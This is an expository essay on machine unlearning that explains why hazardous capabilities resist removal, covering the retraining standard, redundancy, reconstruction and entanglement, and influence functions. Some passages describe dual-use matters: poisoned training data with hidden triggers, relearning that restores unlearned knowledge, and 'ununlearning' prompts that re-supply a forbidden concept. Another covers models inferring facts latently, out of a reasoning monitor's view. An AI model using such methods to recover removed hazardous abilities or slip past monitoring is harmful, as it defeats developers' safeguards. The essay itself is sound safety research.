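# Why hazardous capabilities are harder to unlearn than specific documents

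## Removing a document and removing a capability

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget something. The field grew largely out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. A company can easily delete a row from a customer database, but if it has already trained a model on that row, the obvious remedy is to train a new model without it. Researchers looked for methods that required less computation. Safety researchers later adopted the idea because they want large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to lose the ability to help with a biological weapon or a network intrusion while keeping their other abilities. The field has grown fast. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found 810 papers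 when they searched a preprint server in December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

The two purposes share a name and many methods. They differ in how the unwanted thing got into the model.

### How training mixes its sources

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds in a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, and repeats this with the next batch. If a batch contains both a recipe and a court ruling, the program combines the corrections for both into a single shift. By the end, each weight is the sum of an enormous number of small corrections from unrelated texts, and later corrections have partly undone or built upon earlier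 ones. No region of the model corresponds to the recipe. As Bogen and colleagues explain, one can find and delete an item in a training dataset, as in a database, but not in the model trained on it.

Here, a document is a text in the training data, such as an article or a web page. A fact is something a document states, and other documents may state it too. A skill is a procedure, such as translation or long division, that a model can apply to inputs that weren't in its training data. A capability is broader than a skill. It is something a model can do, such as finding the fault in a program, usually by combining facts and skills. The boundary between skills and capabilities is loose, but that matters little here.

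The important distinction is between information that appears literally in the training data and information that does not. Bogen and colleagues call the first kind observed information; a sentence giving Susan's phone number is an example. Latent information never appears in the data but follows from patterns in it. If one text says Carlos will be at Susan's party on Thursday and another says Susan's home is in Philadelphia, a model may be able to infer where Carlos will be on Thursday, though no text states it. Furthest from the literal data are what they call "higher-order concepts", such as artistic styles and mathematical reasoning, though they concede that the line between these and ordinary latent information is somewhat arbitrary. Anyone who finds observed information in a dataset can delete it, but a skill has no corresponding entry to delete. An ability is a distributed capability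 if many sources support it and no single one is necessary for it.

### The retraining standard

Let $D$ be the training data and let $F$, the forget set, be the part of it whose effect somebody wants gone. The rest, $R = D \setminus F$, is the retain set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which examples come up, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. For that reason Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, following earlier work, define unlearning by comparing probability distributions over models. Write $\Theta_S$ for the random model that comes from training on a dataset $S$. An unlearning procedure takes the model $\Theta_D$ and the forget set $F$ and returns an altered model $\Theta'$. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every $D$ and every $F$ within it,

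$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the distribution of the resulting model. In words: nobody could tell, even with full access to the weights, whether the model came from the unlearning procedure or from a fresh training run that never included $F$.

Hardly anyone can meet this for a large model, so most researchers settle for an approximate version. They pick a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance $\tau$, and require

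$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau.$$

The distance may concern the weights themselves or only the model's behavior on some set of prompts. A popular choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much any one record can influence a result. For every set $A$ of possible outcomes it requires

$$\Pr(\Theta' \in A) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(\Theta_R \in A) + \delta,$$

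and the same with the two models exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome may be more than about 10.5 percent likelier for one model than for the other. Yoon and his co-authors accept that several measures are reasonable. The baseline, though, is always the model retrained on $R$, and the test of whether an unlearned model behaves like that one is the retraining standard.

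Some methods achieve exact unlearning without retraining on all the data. In SISA training (2021), a developer splits the data into $N$ separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their outputs. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it, which takes roughly $1/N$ of the compute of full retraining. Ken Ziyu Liu (2024) points out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that the design itself proves the record's influence is gone, since the other models never trained on it. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge the approach rarely practical for modern language models. It needs far more storage, and developers must plan for it before training begins.

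### One article among eleven

Suppose a local newspaper and ten other outlets report that a town's bridge will close for repairs on a certain Monday, and a model trains on all eleven articles. The newspaper then asks the developer to remove its article, and the developer retrains the model from scratch without it, which is the most thorough way to remove it. The new model can still give the date of the closure because it learned the date from the other ten articles, though it may have lost a turn of phrase that only the first newspaper used. An unlearning method that left the model unable to give the date would therefore fail the retraining standard by removing too much.

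Fitting a straight line is a simple example with the same structure. If the points all lie exactly on a line, deleting one and refitting leaves the line unchanged, as long as at least two points remain. Ken Ziyu Liu concludes that an ideal unlearning algorithm should likewise do nothing when the example to be removed fits perfectly with the rest of the training data.

CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, so its training data left out unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for a model retrained without those images. When they prompted it with the character's name, it generated a recognizable Mickey, apparently because it had learned from visitors' snapshots taken at places such as Disney World. This one picture shows that a model can generate the character without those images, but not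 how often that happens.

The same reasoning carries over from facts to abilities. Let $c(\Theta)$ be a model's score on a test of some ability. Perfect deletion of $F$ lowers the expected score by

$$\mathbb{E}\,c(\Theta_D) - \mathbb{E}\,c(\Theta_R),$$

which is close to zero whenever the retain set alone suffices to teach the ability. If a developer perfectly deletes one virology paper and thousands of textbooks and articles still teach the same laboratory methods, the deletion may remove no capability at all. That would be the correct result. It would also be useless to someone worried about misuse.

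The definition does allow a forget set $F$ large enough to contain every text that bears on the dangerous ability, and the retraining standard would then describe what the safety researcher wants. But those texts are hard to list. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Spiderman. A developer who deletes the copyrighted images may leave in photographs of children dressed as Spiderman for Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue may well work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody objected to. Ken Ziyu Liu describes the same problem with text, since a newspaper can list its own articles but not every quotation and paraphrase of them.

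Sometimes a forget set is itself the source of an ability. Yoon, Jun and No use the term derived capability for a competence that plausibly comes from training on $F$ and extends beyond the examples in it. They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by a rival's model. The developer's model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the developer is later asked to unlearn those solutions, and a model retrained without them lacks the general improvement, the unlearned model must lack it too. Making the model refuse the original exercises would not show that the improvement is gone. Data poisoning is a harsher test, because an attacker plants examples to cause a behavior on other inputs, such as a response to a hidden trigger. Yoon, Jun and No cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior,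 even when given the poisoned examples as the forget set.

### Four grades of difficulty

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) rank the targets of unlearning by difficulty. The easiest are identifiable data points, such as one person's records, whose removal they call "relatively straightforward". General knowledge spread over many training examples is harder to remove. A developer may still be able to trace it, but only by finding all of those examples. Harder again is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so its danger depends on context. Details of a software vulnerability, for example, help both the engineer who patches it and the intruder. The hardest targets are abilities that arise when a model combines basic skills. For example, language comprehension and reasoning together produce sophisticated problem-solving,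 and nobody can identify the training examples responsible for it.

On their account, attribution gets harder along this scale, meaning that it becomes harder to tell which training data produced the thing. This fits the first, second and fourth grades well, but dual-use knowledge fits less well. A fact that is both dangerous and useful might appear in a single paper that any search would find. The developer's difficulty would then be deciding whether to remove it, since removal takes something from legitimate users. Barez and colleagues add that a model without a detailed grasp of security flaws may be worse at recognizing and avoiding them.

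The top grade bears most directly on safety. The paper argues that a model that keeps ordinary programming knowledge might use it to rebuild a security exploit that a developer has removed. It also suggests that a model stripped of one route to a hazardous chemical might arrive at another. The paper reports no experiment of its own in which either happened. "Relatively straightforward" also does not mean solved, as the difficulty with poisoned examples suggests.

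Ken Ziyu Liu instead ranks unlearning targets by how many other pieces of knowledge they connect to. By his ranking, car accidents in Palo Alto should be easier to unlearn than who the American president is, which should be easier than the fact that the sun rises every day. Many other facts depend on a basic fact, so removing it either leaves contradictions or removes much else too. He offers this as intuition and acknowledges how little anyone knows. He finds it plausible that examples from late in training are easy to remove because nothing has built on them yet, but also that they are hard to remove because the model has had no time to forget them.

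### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods meant to meet the retraining standard. They argue that a request to remove a capability usually starts from a policy about what the model should and should not do, and the policy leaves much undecided. A model that must not assist with bombs might refuse only step-by-step instructions, or broadly relevant chemistry as well. If the target is the author Stephen King, it might or might not include discussion of the films. Somebody has to settle such questions before there is a forget set to leave out of retraining. Yoon, Jun and No would give other names to most of what is now called unlearning in language models. Some methods lower the probability of chosen outputs, which they call suppression. Others scramble the model's internal activity on a topic until its answers become useless, overwrite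 one association with another, or train the model to say that it does not know.

The complaint matters in practice because the word affects what researchers accept as proof. Most evaluations count a failure to answer as forgetting. On WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, a lower score counts as success, and there is no retrained model to compare against. Yet a model retrained without a particular text will often still answer questions about it partly correctly. A method that produces blanket refusals therefore gets a better forgetting score than true retraining would, even though the resulting model behaves less like a retrained one.

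Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the word broadly and on purpose. Their definition covers the influence of a target and the model capabilities that go with it. They point to an earlier attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter, whose aim was to stop it from producing such content whether it had come from the novels, blog posts or news articles. The forget set in their account need not belong to the training data at all; a developer can write or generate texts that stand in for the concept. A common objective is then

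$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in \mathcal{D}_f}\,\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in \mathcal{D}_r}\,\ell(y \mid x;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The first term trains the model to give a chosen replacement response $y_f$, such as a refusal, to prompts from the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$. The second keeps its behavior steady on the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$, which is now a sample of text or tasks on which the model should still perform well, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula does not include the retrained model $\Theta_R$.

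There are good arguments for using "unlearning" broadly, some of which Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. In many deployments the main risk is that a user will extract something harmful, so a model that reliably withholds it does what its owner needs. Developers may also lack the records or computing power to retrain a frontier model, and the term is already widely used. Yoon and colleagues reply that retraining remains a distinct goal even when it is infeasible, so a researcher who cannot retrain should compare against a stated substitute or claim only that the model no longer discloses the material. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided each qualifier is tied to a particular kind of evidence.

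The two camps differ less in substance than their vocabulary suggests. Liu and colleagues also want unlearning to generalize beyond the listed samples, because deleting those alone would leave the concept in place. The narrow definition adds a warning that success at removing documents is weak evidence of success at removing a capability, and vice versa. A method can match the retraining standard on a small forget set and leave a hazardous ability untouched, or it can suppress the ability without matching any retrained model.

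### Where a developer can act, and how to test the result

A developer can try to keep a capability out of a model before, during or after training. Data filtering removes selected documents, or single tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), from the data before training. Localization trains the model so that the chosen knowledge collects in known parameters, which the developer can later switch off. Post-hoc unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it forgets a target.

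Whichever route the developer takes, a model that gives no answer may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped producing it. A relearning test helps distinguish these cases. The experimenter trains the unlearned model further, typically on a little text, and measures how fast the old performance returns. Quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The choice of text matters because text that contains the answers will teach them to any model. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training on harmless, unrelated material brought hazardous knowledge back. Such material could hardly have taught the models that knowledge, so the earlier unlearning had mostly hidden it.

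Relearning speed means little without a reference model for comparison. Yoon, Jun and No propose giving the same further training to a model retrained without $F$, and counting only the unlearned model's advantage over it as a sign of leftover influence. Such a reference rarely exists for a whole capability in a large model, so they suggest substitutes, including a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before $F$ entered training. A distributed capability raises another problem that a better reference model would not solve. If the retain set still holds most of the ingredients, even a model that never saw the forget set may learn the capability quickly. The unlearned model would then match its reference and pass the test, but anyone able to train it further could still restore the capability with little training.

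## Arguments that a widely supported capability should resist removal

Most studies of unlearning in language models focus on removing particular pieces of data, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), although people often want to remove something more abstract, such as an unsafe skill. There are four main reasons to expect a capability to be harder to remove than specific data: many texts teach it, a model can rebuild it from what remains, it shares parts of the network with harmless abilities, and nobody can list all the text responsible for it. Each reason rests on assumptions that fit some capabilities better than others.

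### Redundancy

Suppose $n$ documents teach an ability, all equally well, and a model can learn it from any $m$ of them. A filter with recall $r$ finds $rn$ of these documents and leaves $(1-r)n$ in the training data. The model fails to learn the ability only if fewer than $m$ remain:

$$(1-r)\,n < m, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r > 1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

If $n = 10{,}000$ and 250 documents suffice, the filter may miss at most 249, so recall must exceed 97.5 percent. If 50 suffice, recall must exceed 99.5 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, and only experiments can show what recall real filters reach.

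Suppose $n$ documents support a capability and any $m$ of them are enough to learn it. The capability is hard to remove when $n$ is much larger than $m$, as it is for laboratory methods that thousands of textbooks explain. If $m = n$, deleting any one document removes the capability, however large $n$ is. A fact found in only one article is the case $n = m = 1$.

Real documents differ in how much they teach, so a filter's recall alone does not show whether it will keep a model from learning a capability. Suppose that a model needs 250 units of instruction, that 100 of the 10,000 documents are detailed manuals worth 50 units each, and that the other 9,900 mention the subject in passing and are worth 0.01 units each. A filter that removes only 97 manuals succeeds with a recall below 1 percent, because the remaining documents supply 249 units. A filter that removes every passing mention and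 95 manuals fails with a recall of 99.95 percent, because the last five manuals supply exactly 250 units.

Documents are also not independent. A model learns little more from forty copies of an article than from one, so a raw count overstates the surplus. A filter's misses also cluster. For example, a filter built on English text may overlook everything in another language, leaving a complete account of the subject. Abilities probably fade gradually as sources disappear, in which case a filter that removes too few to reach the threshold still weakens the model.

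Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested the basic idea on image classifiers by altering a small share of the training images so that the model learned something false. In one experiment, they whitened a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labeled them all as the same class, which taught the model to assign any image with that mark to that class. In another, they swapped the labels on half the images of two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then retrained from scratch without a random portion of the altered images. Even when they had altered only 1 percent of the training data and left out 80 percent of those images, the remaining altered images, 0.2 percent of the training data, were enough to preserve the effect. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) summarizes the research similarly, reporting that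 existing methods deteriorate quickly once developers have identified less than 80 percent of the harmful data.

But the recall formula applies only when a developer retrains on the remaining data. A method that edits the trained weights can in principle use a few examples to find the whole effect, and Goel and colleagues found one that sometimes did. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens chosen weights, removed the effect of the pixel mark when they gave it just 10 percent of the altered images. A few were probably enough because all of those images carried the same mark. The method failed completely on the swapped labels, and removing the mark's effect noticeably lowered the classifier's general accuracy. A patch of white pixels is also much simpler to find than a laboratory skill. Still, the result shows that surplus sources do not always make removal impossible.

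### Reconstruction

A model that loses a conclusion can reach it again if it keeps the facts that imply it and can reason from them. The developer cannot simply remove those facts as well, because legitimate users need them.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, worked this out for an invented family. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, so anyone who extracts these two facts can infer the first. (In a real family Wyatt might have a different mother, but the rules of the invented family allow the inference.) Let $K$ be the facts a model knows and $\mathcal{R}$ the rules of inference. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, \mathcal{R})$ contains $K$ and everything that repeated use of the rules can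 add. A method that removes a set of facts $U$ "deeply unlearns" a fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ \mathcal{R}).$$

A set $U$ of removed facts is minimal if restoring any one of them would make the conclusion recoverable. Suppose a conclusion follows from facts 1 and 2 together, from facts 2 and 3 together, and from facts 4 and 5 together, and that none of the five follows from the others. Besides the conclusion itself, the developer must remove at least one fact from each pair. No fact belongs to all three pairs, so removing one is not enough. Removing fact 2 blocks the first two derivations, and removing either fact 4 or fact 5 blocks the last, so the smallest sets are $\{2,4\}$ and $\{2,5\}$. The sets $\{1,3,4\}$ and $\{1,3,5\}$ are larger but also minimal in Wu and colleagues' sense.

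The smallest cut may not be the best one, because each fact also has legitimate uses. Suppose that removing fact 2 makes 40 legitimate questions unanswerable, while removing fact 1 or fact 3 does so for five each, fact 4 for ten, and fact 5 for 20. If these losses add up, the cut $\{2,4\}$ makes 50 questions unanswerable and $\{1,3,4\}$ only 20. If there is also an unnoticed derivation from facts 3 and 6, $\{2,4\}$ fails, while $\{1,3,4\}$ happens to block it by removing fact 3.

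Wu and colleagues built a family of 100 invented people with 400 relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Removing a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts, and none of the four unlearning methods they tested managed this without considerable losses elsewhere. For more than half of the facts, they found between six and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove. To score a method, they look for the minimal set that best matches what it removed. They note that this search can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their approximate procedure picks one fact at random from each derivation, does the same for every derivation of the facts it has picked, and then restores whatever it did not need to remove. All this assumes complete lists of facts and rules, which nobody has for virology.

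Some facts don't follow from anything else. None of the 48 rules yields a person's year of birth, for instance. A model that has lost that fact might guess a range from the ages of relatives but could not derive the exact year. Much scientific knowledge is similar because it had to be found by experiment. The reconstruction argument applies best to procedures that follow from general principles, and poorly to measurements and other results that a model could not have predicted.

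*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to models that have undergone perfect unlearning. The paper divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can define from axioms. Its toy world has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer forbids the model to reason about tigers and removes the concept completely. All six axioms remain, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. If a user then describes a big, striped cat in a prompt, the model can reason about it as before.

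The mechanism is in-context learning, the ability of a language model to take up a new task from a description in its prompt, without any change to its weights. "Ununlearning" is the use of this ability to give a model knowledge that a developer removed or that it never had. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, the user looks for a prompt that makes

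$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

Better unlearning cannot help here, because the best it can do is produce a model that never saw the word "tiger". Shumailov and colleagues give a second example, in which a developer removes every text that uses the word "bomb". A user describes a substance with the relevant properties under another name, and the model derives a recipe from the chemistry it has retained. They conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They add that filters have limits too, partly because the same query can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

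Shumailov and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and its strength depends on how much the user has to supply. A user can define a tiger in one sentence. But if the missing knowledge is a long procedure with many points at which a novice would go wrong, a user who can describe it in a prompt hardly needs the model. Removing a word and its definition is also a weak form of removal, since the dangerous part of bomb-making is the chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues would reply that high-school chemistry needs much of the same material, which is a fair point about elementary facts but a weaker one about specialized facts that no school teaches.

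A model may also reconstruct information without a user's help. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no single training document contains. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on documents that each gave the distance or direction between a known city and an unnamed place such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not infer the answer from a nearby city or match a memorized figure. After about 5,000 examples for each of five places, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models estimated a coin's bias from single flips and stated a function's formula from examples of its inputs and outputs.

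Redacting a hazardous fact could fail in the same way if hints remain in standard laboratory protocols, which is the risk that concerned the researchers. But the hints in their experiments were far more plentiful and uniform than those a filter is likely to miss. The model had also already learned about Paris and only had to recognize it under another name, although the functions task did not allow such an easy match. The researchers call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so the weakness of these old models is little evidence that newer ones will be weak too.

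### Entanglement

A hazardous capability may also resist removal because a model uses many of the same internal patterns, or representations, for dangerous and benign tasks. An update to the weights that damages one task is therefore likely to damage the other.

A little calculus shows when this happens. Let $L_h$ be the model's error on a hazardous task and $L_b$ its error on a benign one. Their gradients, $g_h$ and $g_b$, point in the directions in which a change to the weights increases each error fastest. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, takes a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_h$. To a first approximation, the benign error then changes by

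$$\Delta L_b \approx \eta\, g_b \cdot g_h = \eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_h\rVert \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they are perpendicular, the benign task is unaffected. If they point in similar directions, it gets worse.

Removal can still be possible when the overlap is large, because a developer can subtract the part of the step that lies along $g_b$. To a first approximation, the benign error then stays the same, while the hazardous error still rises by $\eta\lVert g_h\rVert^2(1-\cos^2\varphi)$. With $\cos\varphi = 0.8$, that is 36 percent of the original effect. But a useful model has many benign abilities, and protecting each one rules out another direction for the step, so together they may leave very little of $g_h$. The developer can also protect only the abilities that the retain set covers. And the approximation holds only for small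 steps, whereas unlearning takes many steps.

Barez and colleagues expect the overlap to be worse for capabilities than for facts, because a capability draws on many pieces of knowledge and is therefore spread more widely through the weights. They also warn that damage accumulates when a developer handles removal requests one after another, since each new removal starts from a model that earlier ones have weakened.

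The strongest challenge to this argument comes from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which agrees that harmful and benign abilities share general representations but attributes the failure of earlier methods to disrupting them. According to the paper, this disruption harms the benign abilities, and further training easily repairs it, which brings the harmful ability back. The paper's method changes only the representations specific to the unwanted facts. It reportedly withstands retraining more than 30 times better than earlier methods on the WMDP benchmark, with a thirtieth of the disruption. If this result holds up, entanglement is partly a result of crude methods.

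The same researchers say that their approach suits knowledge because the relevant representations are specific to particular facts and so fairly rare. It suits tendencies such as deceptiveness less well, because the representations behind them are common throughout the training text. They do not say how well it suits skills. It should work better for a skill that consists mostly of specialist facts than for one that consists mostly of general reasoning.

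### Specification

Nobody can list every text that contributes to the ability to culture a virus, so any forget set for that ability will be incomplete. Shumailov and colleagues therefore define the target of content regulation as whatever information would let the model produce the forbidden content, regardless of which data it came from.

The same problem arises with facts. Yoon and colleagues ask what it would mean for a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, and whether it should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A developer could formally map related facts and remove everything within a certain distance of the target, but the training data does not determine what that distance should be.

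Barez and colleagues expect developers to remove capabilities by trial and error. They compare the task to choosing a reward for a reinforcement learning system, which often finds unforeseen ways to earn the reward, so the designer has to revise it. Similarly, a developer would remove one form of a harmful ability, discover another and extend the unlearning target to include it. This may produce an adequate target, but the developer can correct each omission only after somebody has found it.

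An incomplete list of examples defeats an unlearning method only if the method cannot generalize beyond it. A developer can use known examples to find others, as a spam filter does. Goel and colleagues treat this as a statistical problem, whose difficulty depends on how many examples the developer has, how complex the data is and how well hidden the remaining examples are. They cite results in learning theory which suggest that finding the remaining examples may be impossible when the known ones are few and the rest are well hidden. Unlike their poisoned images, hazardous text is not usually written to evade detection, but the supply of examples is still a constraint. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* reports that existing collections of biological and cybersecurity text for unlearning consist mostly of benign material, and estimates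 that full protection in those fields would require removing orders of magnitude more facts.

A developer can also draw a broad boundary, for example by leaving out all of virology instead of deciding which virology papers are dangerous. How much this disadvantages legitimate users depends on the field. Few customers of a general chatbot would miss advanced virology, but many would miss programming, which provides much of the ability to attack computer systems.

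### Skills that depend on facts

Some safety researchers think the arguments so far exaggerate the difference between facts, which a developer can hope to remove, and skills, which seem to be spread throughout the model. They argue that most skills require particular facts. Nobody can write a Python program without knowing Python's syntax. Writing a recursive function, one that calls itself, requires knowing a few patterns that a language model probably could not reinvent on its own, especially without room to write out intermediate steps. A developer who removed the syntax and the patterns would remove the skill, even if the model's general ability to reason remained intact.

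In the derivation example, this reply amounts to searching for a bottleneck. If the three derivations had used facts 1 and 2, facts 2 and 3, and facts 2 and 5, removing fact 2 would have blocked them all. Hazardous skills may well have such bottlenecks. A person who understands biology in general but lacks a few specialized techniques cannot make a dangerous pathogen, and those techniques may have few legitimate uses. If so, the developer doesn't need to remove most of what supports the capability.

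Removing a set of facts instead of a skill is progress, but a single fact can still appear in many documents. Python's syntax appears in an enormous number of texts, so the redundancy argument applies to it too. The approach works best for facts that are necessary for the skill, rare in the training data and hard to rediscover. It works less well the more a skill depends on practice and judgment. An experienced programmer's knowledge does not reduce to a list of statements, and neither, as far as anyone can tell, does a model's. Fewer facts will also be suitable targets as models improve, because a more capable model can rediscover more of what a developer has removed.

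### Making a model reason in the open

In a 2023 online debate, safety researchers discussed hazards that a model could put together from individually innocuous data. A developer could drop identifiably dangerous documents before training, but a model might still learn to carry out cyberattacks from ordinary computer science textbooks, and much of the work on unlearning did not address that case. One participant replied that removing the identifiable documents would still be worthwhile. A model that has to work out a dangerous procedure instead of recalling it may have to write down its reasoning step by step, which a developer can monitor.

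In this reply, the premise of the reconstruction argument is true but does not make removal pointless. Recall happens inside the network, where it is hard to observe. A long derivation in words gives a monitor many chances to notice what is going on and the model many chances to make a mistake. If a derivation takes ten steps and the model has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 35 percent chance of getting them all right.

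How much this helps depends on whether models need to write their reasoning down. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with questions that require two facts. They invented 693 sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, including GPT-4o. For 450 of the sets, they also trained the models on the combined question of where Russ's spouse was born, and they held back the combined questions for the other 243 as a test. The models had learned the single facts and did well on the new combined questions when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

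One of the models still failed after the researchers trained it to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones. Storing them in the wrong order could have explained the failure, because a network processes text one layer after another and can combine two facts in a single pass only if it looks up the first in an earlier layer than the second. Earlier research suggests a different obstacle. As *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts, a model often retrieves the linking item, here Hay, but then does not use it in its higher layers.

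The experiment's other results weaken what would otherwise be strong support for the monitoring reply. Balesni and colleagues found that models can often combine an invented fact with one they learned in their original training. For example, a model fine-tuned on the invented fact that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language without writing out any reasoning. Models also succeeded when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document. These conditions are closer to the one that matters for safety, because most of the ingredients of a hazardous ability would be ordinary facts from the original training data, where related facts often appear together. Models in the city experiment also made inferences without writing them out. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors directly on models that attempt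 complete tasks.

A hazardous project would take far more than two reasoning steps, and a model that can do two without writing them down may still need to write out twenty. Removal that forces a model to write out such derivations helps a company that runs the model on its own servers and reads its reasoning, even when the removal is incomplete. It offers much less protection once the company has published the weights, because people can then run the model on their own computers and let it reason at any length with nobody watching.

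## Tracing facts and skills to their training documents

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents. A few of them contained scraps of French, such as an English sentence introducing the phrase "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that researchers could still get basic French out of the model. A filter for French documents would have left all of those scraps in place.

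The episode suggests that an ability can come from scattered sources, but it doesn't show how many sources it takes or which ones matter. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would show this directly, but that is too expensive. Researchers instead estimate how much each document contributed to an output, a practice called data attribution.

### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how much a particular output would have changed if training had given one document slightly more weight. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made it practical for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

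Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the training documents and $\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ the error on document $z$ of a model with weights $\theta$. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average error. If document $z_m$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the best weights become

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta).$$

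At the best weights, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how the weights move:

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

The minus sign makes the step go against the gradient, which lowers the error on $z_m$. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measure how sharply the average error curves as the weights change. Its inverse makes the step small in directions where changing the weights would sharply raise the error on the other documents, and larger in directions where it would not.

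Now let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability that the model gives a certain answer. By the chain rule, the influence of $z_m$ on it is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

A positive value means more weight on the document makes the answer more likely. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ estimates the effect of adding another copy of the document, and setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ estimates the effect of removing it.

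A small example shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted by least squares to ten numbers, so that $\theta$ is their average, 5. One of the ten is 16. With the error $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for that number is $5 - 16 = -11$, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower $\theta$ by 1.1. The other nine numbers average about 3.78, so the actual drop is 1.22. The prediction is close when one number is removed, but when nine are removed, the nine predictions add up to only a tenth of the actual change. A similar error can arise when a developer removes a few thousand documents together, because they may hold nearly all the evidence on one subject even though they are a tiny part of the training corpus.

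Large models require further approximations. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues used a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and represents each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, but developers stop training large models earlier, and many sets of weights would do about equally well. The method therefore estimates a more local effect, namely how the model would shift if the document counted for more while a penalty kept the weights and outputs close to their present values. Grosse and colleagues expect such estimates to miss large reorganizations of a network during training, which may be how some abilities arise.

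### How influence spreads over documents

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Their queries ranged from completing a factual sentence to writing code. They searched at least 10 million passages from the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

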